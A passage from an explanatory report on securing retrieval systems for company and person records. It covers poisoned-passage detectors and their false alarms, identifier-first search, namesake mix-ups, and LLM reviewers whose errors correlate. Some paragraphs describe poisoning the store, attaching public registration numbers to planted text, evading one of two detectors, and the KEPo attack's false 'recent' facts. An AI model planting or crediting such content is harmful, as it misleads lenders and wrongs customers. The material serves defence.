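share of alerts that are real = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of passages that are planted, t is the share of planted passages the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. To make half the alerts real in this example, f would have to fall to about one in 800,000. The 5% cutoff used by Xian and colleagues would flag about 400,000 genuine passages if the whole store resembled their trusted documents, though they designed the filter for new documents on protected subjects.

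Chen and colleagues give the same warning about checking questions, and recommend TRACE only as a first screen. If attacks affected 100 of 100,000 questions, the balanced setting would correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 13,000 others. If the system refused every flagged question, it would leave about one in eight of all questions unanswered.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors with independent errors and false-positive rates of 0.1% would both flag only about eight of the 8 million genuine passages. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual genuine document may have both strange wording and a strange vector. Requiring both alerts also lets an attacker escape by evading either detector.

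A detector's alarms are more dependable when it checks a smaller and riskier group of passages. If the ten planted passages arrived in a batch of 2,000 from a new supplier, the same detector, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, would raise about two false alarms alongside the ten real ones. RAGForensics benefits similarly because it examines only the texts retrieved for a reported wrong answer. To narrow the search like this, an organisation has to record where each passage came from and when it entered the store.

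## Tying answers to verified identifiers and controlled records

A retrieval system can avoid many mix-ups by identifying the entity a question is about before it searches for text. If it finds the registration number of Tarnwick Freight Ltd and then searches only documents filed under that number, a namesake's records can't reach the language model, however similar their wording.

### Identify first, search second

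An identifier-first system works as follows:

1. Software picks out the name in the question, along with any other identifying details.
2. It looks these up in a trusted table of entities and retrieves a canonical identifier.
3. If no candidate is a good enough match, the system replies that it has no record. If two candidates are too close, it asks the user to choose.
4. The retriever searches only the items filed under the chosen identifier.

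A simple rule for when to refuse or ask uses the scores of the two best candidates, s₁ and s₂. The system continues only if

s₁ ≥ τ and s₁ − s₂ ≥ δ

where τ is the lowest acceptable score and δ is the smallest acceptable lead. Suppose τ is 0.85 and δ is 0.05. If an analyst asks about "Tarnwick Freight" and the two companies score 0.90 and 0.88, the system asks which one the analyst means. A larger δ prevents more mix-ups but interrupts users more often. Someone could also register a company with a similar name to make the system keep asking, although this would cause delays rather than wrong answers.

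The filter also keeps out planted text, provided the attacker can't attach the company's number to it. Registration numbers are usually public, so an attacker can write the number in a document. The system should therefore take the number from a source the document's author doesn't control, such as the official register that supplied the document or the employee who filed it, rather than from the text.

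If the system picks the wrong company at the start, the filter removes the documents that might have revealed the mistake. A false document filed under the right number also passes the filter.

Filtering can also hide genuine records by accident. Some databases run a fast approximate search over the whole store and apply the filter afterwards, so they may discard every candidate. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) describes a search that should have returned eight items but returned none, although 164 met the filter. A database can avoid this by continuing the search until it finds enough items that meet the filter.

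### A test on US company filings

Amin's main experiment compared three ways of answering questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

- **Vector retrieval** returned the eight nearest of 508,714 chunks, which came from the risk sections of 5,210 companies' annual reports.
- **Text-to-SQL** had a language model write a database query and answer from the rows that came back.
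- **Graph retrieval** had a language model find the identifiers of the relevant companies in a knowledge graph. Fixed software then fetched their details and filings by identifier.

All three systems used the same language model. Amin asked each one 20 questions three times, for a total of 180 attempts. To pass, an answer had to name the right entities, mention the right topic, leave out certain wrong companies and, for most questions, cite a correct filing.

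| Type of question | Vector retrieval | Text-to-SQL | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one company disclosed in one document | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Totals and counts across companies | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| A person's companies, with their subsidiaries and risks | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Whether a subsidiary also files in its own right | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

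Vector retrieval did badly on single-document questions, which should have suited it. When Amin asked about Moderna's supply-chain risks, the search returned chunks about supply chains at Entegris, NVIDIA and three other companies. The same question had passed when the store held only one month of filings, so the problem grew with the number of companies whose chunks could rank among the top results.

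The 12 failed attempts at these questions named the right company and topic but cited no filing. Naming them is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because an answer could meet both requirements by repeating the company and topic given in the question.

The result supports restricting the search to one company, but it doesn't show that a graph is necessary. The vector search had no company filter, and its small embedding model could not process long chunks in full. Amin predicts that a filter on the company's SEC identifier would very likely fix the failures on these questions, but did not test one.

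All six confident falsehoods in the experiment came from text-to-SQL, on questions about a person's companies. When asked about Monica Lozano, it listed Mondelez and Ternium, which are connected with Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The database held a unique number for each person, but the model's queries matched surnames. Structured data alone therefore does not ensure that an answer is about the right person, because a query may not use the identifiers.

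For all but one of these questions, Amin deliberately chose a person who shared a surname with someone else in the data, so six falsehoods in 15 attempts is not a typical error rate. More worryingly, a better description of the database increased the number of falsehoods. Text-to-SQL had refused many of these questions, but once the description explained how the database stored names, it started answering them, sometimes about the wrong people. A team that measured only how many questions the system answered would have counted this as an improvement.

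The scoring counted an answer as a falsehood only if it named a wrong company or cited a wrong filing, and graph retrieval produced no such answers. It still made other errors. In one answer, the graph system correctly identified Delaware as the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries but gave the total as 2,415 instead of 62,504. The graph system also used 3.6 times as many tokens as text-to-SQL.

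The system's protection against namesakes depends on the first lookup. The query-writing model's instructions suggested matching people by part of their stored name, such as a surname, so a poorly written query could still return several people's identifiers. In a single trial with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the lookup found only one of a person's three companies. Amin both built the graph and wrote the questions, and calls this the study's most serious weakness.

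### Separate storage and metadata

*MES-RAG* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that stores each entity's data separately. A language model picks the entity from a fixed list, and the retriever searches only that entity's store. On data covering 274 vehicle brands, recall for the top-ranked result rose from 39% when the retriever searched the whole collection to 97% with separate stores.

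A basic RAG system's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%, and four more elaborate systems gained 12 to 14 points. Accuracy was still well below 97%, so finding the right data didn't guarantee a correct answer.

MES-RAG declines to answer if the entity is not on its list. It handled 195 of 200 unrelated questions correctly, including one about Apple's history as a carmaker. A missing company that shares its name with one in the store would be a harder test. In one of Dasanaike's experiments, a name matcher linked about a third of missing names to someone else. Wu and colleagues also tested hostile questions but not false records, so their results don't show how well separate storage resists poisoning.

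Developers can also embed details such as company and year with each chunk, which makes the right company's chunks score higher without excluding the others. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 25 annual reports from five US technology companies. For general questions, the share with a supporting passage in the top five results rose from 33% to 55% when they put the details in front of each chunk's text. It rose to 63% when they embedded the details separately and combined the two vectors:

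combined = normalise(α × text vector + (1 − α) × details vector)

Here, α was 0.5, which weights the two equally, and "normalise" means rescaling the result to length 1. Company and year helped more than section titles. The method would probably do less to separate the two Tarnwick companies, whose names are nearly identical.

*Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues, 2025) tested both embedded details and a form of filtering on 150 questions about company reports. To filter, a language model chose relevant files from one-line summaries and rewrote the question. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the claims in an answer match those in the correct one. Basic vector search scored 32.9.

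| Search method | Plain chunks | Chunks embedded with extra details |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search and reranking | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| The same, after choosing files and rewriting the question | 37.3 | 44.4 |

The extra details, which included the entities in each chunk and questions it could answer, raised the score by 5 to 7 points. Choosing files and rewriting the question made little difference to the final score, but the share of needed facts that appeared in the retrieved text fell from 50.7% to 47.7% with plain chunks and from 48.2% to 42.3% with detailed ones. Dadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the file filter may have been too strict or that rewriting dropped important terms. Neither explanation is a reason to avoid an exact filter on a company number, because that filter wouldn't rely on a model to choose files.

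### Asking which entity the user means

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a system for Swiss company notices. If a name is ambiguous and a search finds several entities, the system lists them and asks the user which one to investigate. When a user selects a company on the accompanying dashboard, the software attaches that company's identifier to the next question, so a phrase such as "this company" refers to the selected company.

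On 60 questions, the system's average correctness was 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for the best system without a graph. Capozzi and Helbing did not test the asking step separately, so its contribution is unknown.

Mistakes about identity also carried over from one question to the next. In one conversation, the system treated a company in liquidation as a separate firm connected to the original, so its later count of connected companies was too high. In another, it gave a new branch's address instead of the headquarters'. Showing the chosen entity beside every answer would give users more chances to notice such errors.

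The notices contain official numbers for companies but no comparable ones for people. The software therefore compares people's names exactly after removing punctuation and sorting the words, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both become the key "doejohn". A middle initial is enough to keep two names apart. This strictness prevents some false merges but causes false splits. Capozzi and Helbing could not count those splits for people without reliable identifiers. Two people with exactly the same name still get the same key, so a lender would need other evidence to separate them.

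### Checking a match before accepting it

Software can compare some attributes exactly instead of scoring how similar two records look. This comparison is most useful when the attributes come from independent sources. For example, two loan applications from the same applicant may agree only because the applicant repeated a false address. Agreement with a public register is better evidence of which company an application describes, but an impostor can copy details from the register. To confirm who sent the application, the lender needs something that isn't public, such as a verified login or bank account.

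The following invented rules show how a lender might treat a new record that could belong to Tarnwick Freight Ltd.

| Comparison with the existing record | Action |
|---|---|
| Same registration number, and all other details agree | Link automatically |
| Same number, but a different incorporation date | Send to a person, because either value could be wrong |
| No number, but a similar name and the same address | Ask for the number before linking |
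| Different number, but the same address | Keep apart if the register confirms both numbers |

Huyut's test with Turkish names gives some support for leaving exact checks to ordinary software, at least when the dates of birth are reliable.

Language models are more useful when the evidence is in descriptions rather than fixed fields. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a staged process for finding duplicate records of sanctioned people and politicians. A conventional name matcher first proposes a pair of records. One language model, in the role of analyst, then decides whether they match, and another, in the role of senior reviewer, checks that decision for reasons to doubt it. If the two models disagree, a person reviews the pair.

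In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity matched. The reviewer model flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in the Gansu delegation, so the pair was sent to a person to decide. In another case, the conventional matcher gave two Austrian deputy councillors a similarity score of 0.97, but the language-model review found that they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns.

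The models also receive written instructions for each type of list, such as a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA. They still make mistakes. For example, some have had trouble handling cases where a defence minister later becomes prime minister, which could cause a false split. OpenSanctions reports that the process has reduced the number of split records in its database, but it gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many false merges the reviewer model prevents.

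### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a matcher proposes 10,000 pairs of records that describe different companies. One model wrongly accepts 10% of them and the other wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 50 pairs. If ρ is 0.25, which is about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept about 213. In the worst case, the first model accepts every pair that the second wrongly accepts, and 500 false merges go through without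 human review.

Other studies found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

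*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Pairing models from different families does not reliably prevent both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Using different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from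 a different family.

None of these studies tested entity matching, so OpenSanctions' opposed roles might still reduce shared errors by making the reviewer model more sceptical. A more sceptical reviewer would also send more correct matches to people for review. Scepticism can't help much if both models read the same false birth date. Giving the reviewer separate evidence, such as a fresh copy of the register entry, is probably more useful than giving it a different role.

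Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Adapted to company records, it would involve asking each model separately whether two records describe the same company and whether they describe different companies. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this for the same 6 of 100 pairs, at least 6 pairs have a shared error. However, the test misses consistent mistakes, so a model that consistently treats two companies with the same name as one would pass.

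The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, applies to most of the businesses it covers from 10 July 2027. It allows banks and other covered businesses to use automated and AI-based decisions in customer due diligence, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, decisions about occasional transactions, and decisions to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. Customers can generally obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

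The rule covers decisions about customers and doesn't set a standard for matching records. A person can also approve a wrong match, as in the Bank of Scotland case, where a reviewer found the customer's sanctions history and still reached the wrong conclusion. To help reviewers catch wrong matches, a bank should show them the original records side by side, including any conflicting values, instead of only a model's summary.

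### Controlling and undoing changes to records

Even a perfect match is of little use if someone can change the record behind it. The table compares controls that limit such changes or make them easier to find and undo.

| Control | Benefit | Remaining problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting who can write | Keeps outsiders from changing records | An authorised person can enter false data | OWASP advice |
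| Separating tenants, the customers who share a database | Keeps one customer's documents out of another's answers | Namesakes within one customer's data can still be confused | OWASP advice |
| Recording the source of every fact | Makes false facts easier to trace and remove | The source may be wrong | Amin measured citations, not recovery from an attack |
| Signing vectors | Reveals later changes | A signature can cover false text | The logic of digital signatures |
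| Keeping merges reversible | Limits lasting damage | People may already have acted on the merged record | Practical reasoning |
| Logging retrievals | Shows which answers used a bad record | Someone has to notice the problem | OWASP advice |

OWASP recommends setting fine-grained permissions, accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, auditing the store regularly and keeping logs that nobody can alter. It also advises organisations to review datasets after combining them, when a false merge is likely to appear. These are sensible precautions, but OWASP gives no figures for how many attacks or mix-ups they prevent.

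Write permissions should differ by field. A clerk who can correct a telephone number may not need permission to change a registration number, and a lender could require a second person to approve any change to an identifier. The customer shouldn't be able to trigger such a change just by uploading a document. These restrictions slow down legitimate updates, so they are best reserved for the fields that determine which records belong together.

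For each fact, the system should record the date given in the source and the date the fact arrived. An attacker can write any date in a document. The KEPo attack, for example, presented false facts as recent developments. Because the system sets the arrival date itself, an investigator can use it to find everything that came from a suspicious supplier after a certain day.

These labels have to stay attached to the facts in any knowledge graph. In He's test on building rules, information from an excluded file still reached the model because the graph's descriptions had no source labels. Every edge in Amin's graph includes the number of the filing that supports it, and none of the graph system's 60 answers was marked as correct but lacking a citation. *EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution. It uses extracted facts only to find the original passages, and the language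 model writes its answer from those passages. This gives the model a chance to correct an extraction error, but not an error in the passage itself.

A digital signature can protect the link between a vector, its text and its entity. When a document arrives, software combines the text, the vector, the company number and the name of the embedding model, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check whether any of these has changed. Wanger's scheme signs vectors for the same reason. A signature doesn't show that the text was true or the company number correct at signing. An attacker who steals the key can also sign anything.

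To make a merge reversible, the system should keep the original records and store the merge as a link between them, with the date, the reason and the person or program responsible. Removing the link then restores the separate records. In the Swiss system, a language model extracts people and companies from the text of notices. If an extracted record has the same name as an official entry connected to the same notice, the software deletes the extracted record and transfers its connections to the official entry, instead of linking the two. If it merged two people by mistake, an investigator would probably have to return to the original notice to separate them.

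Undoing a merge also means correcting everything the system built from it, including golden records, embeddings and summaries. If a lender has already refused a loan because the software attached a namesake's debts to the applicant, separating the records won't reverse that decision. Staff can use the retrieval logs to find which answers used the merged record, then review the decisions based on those answers and contact the affected customers.
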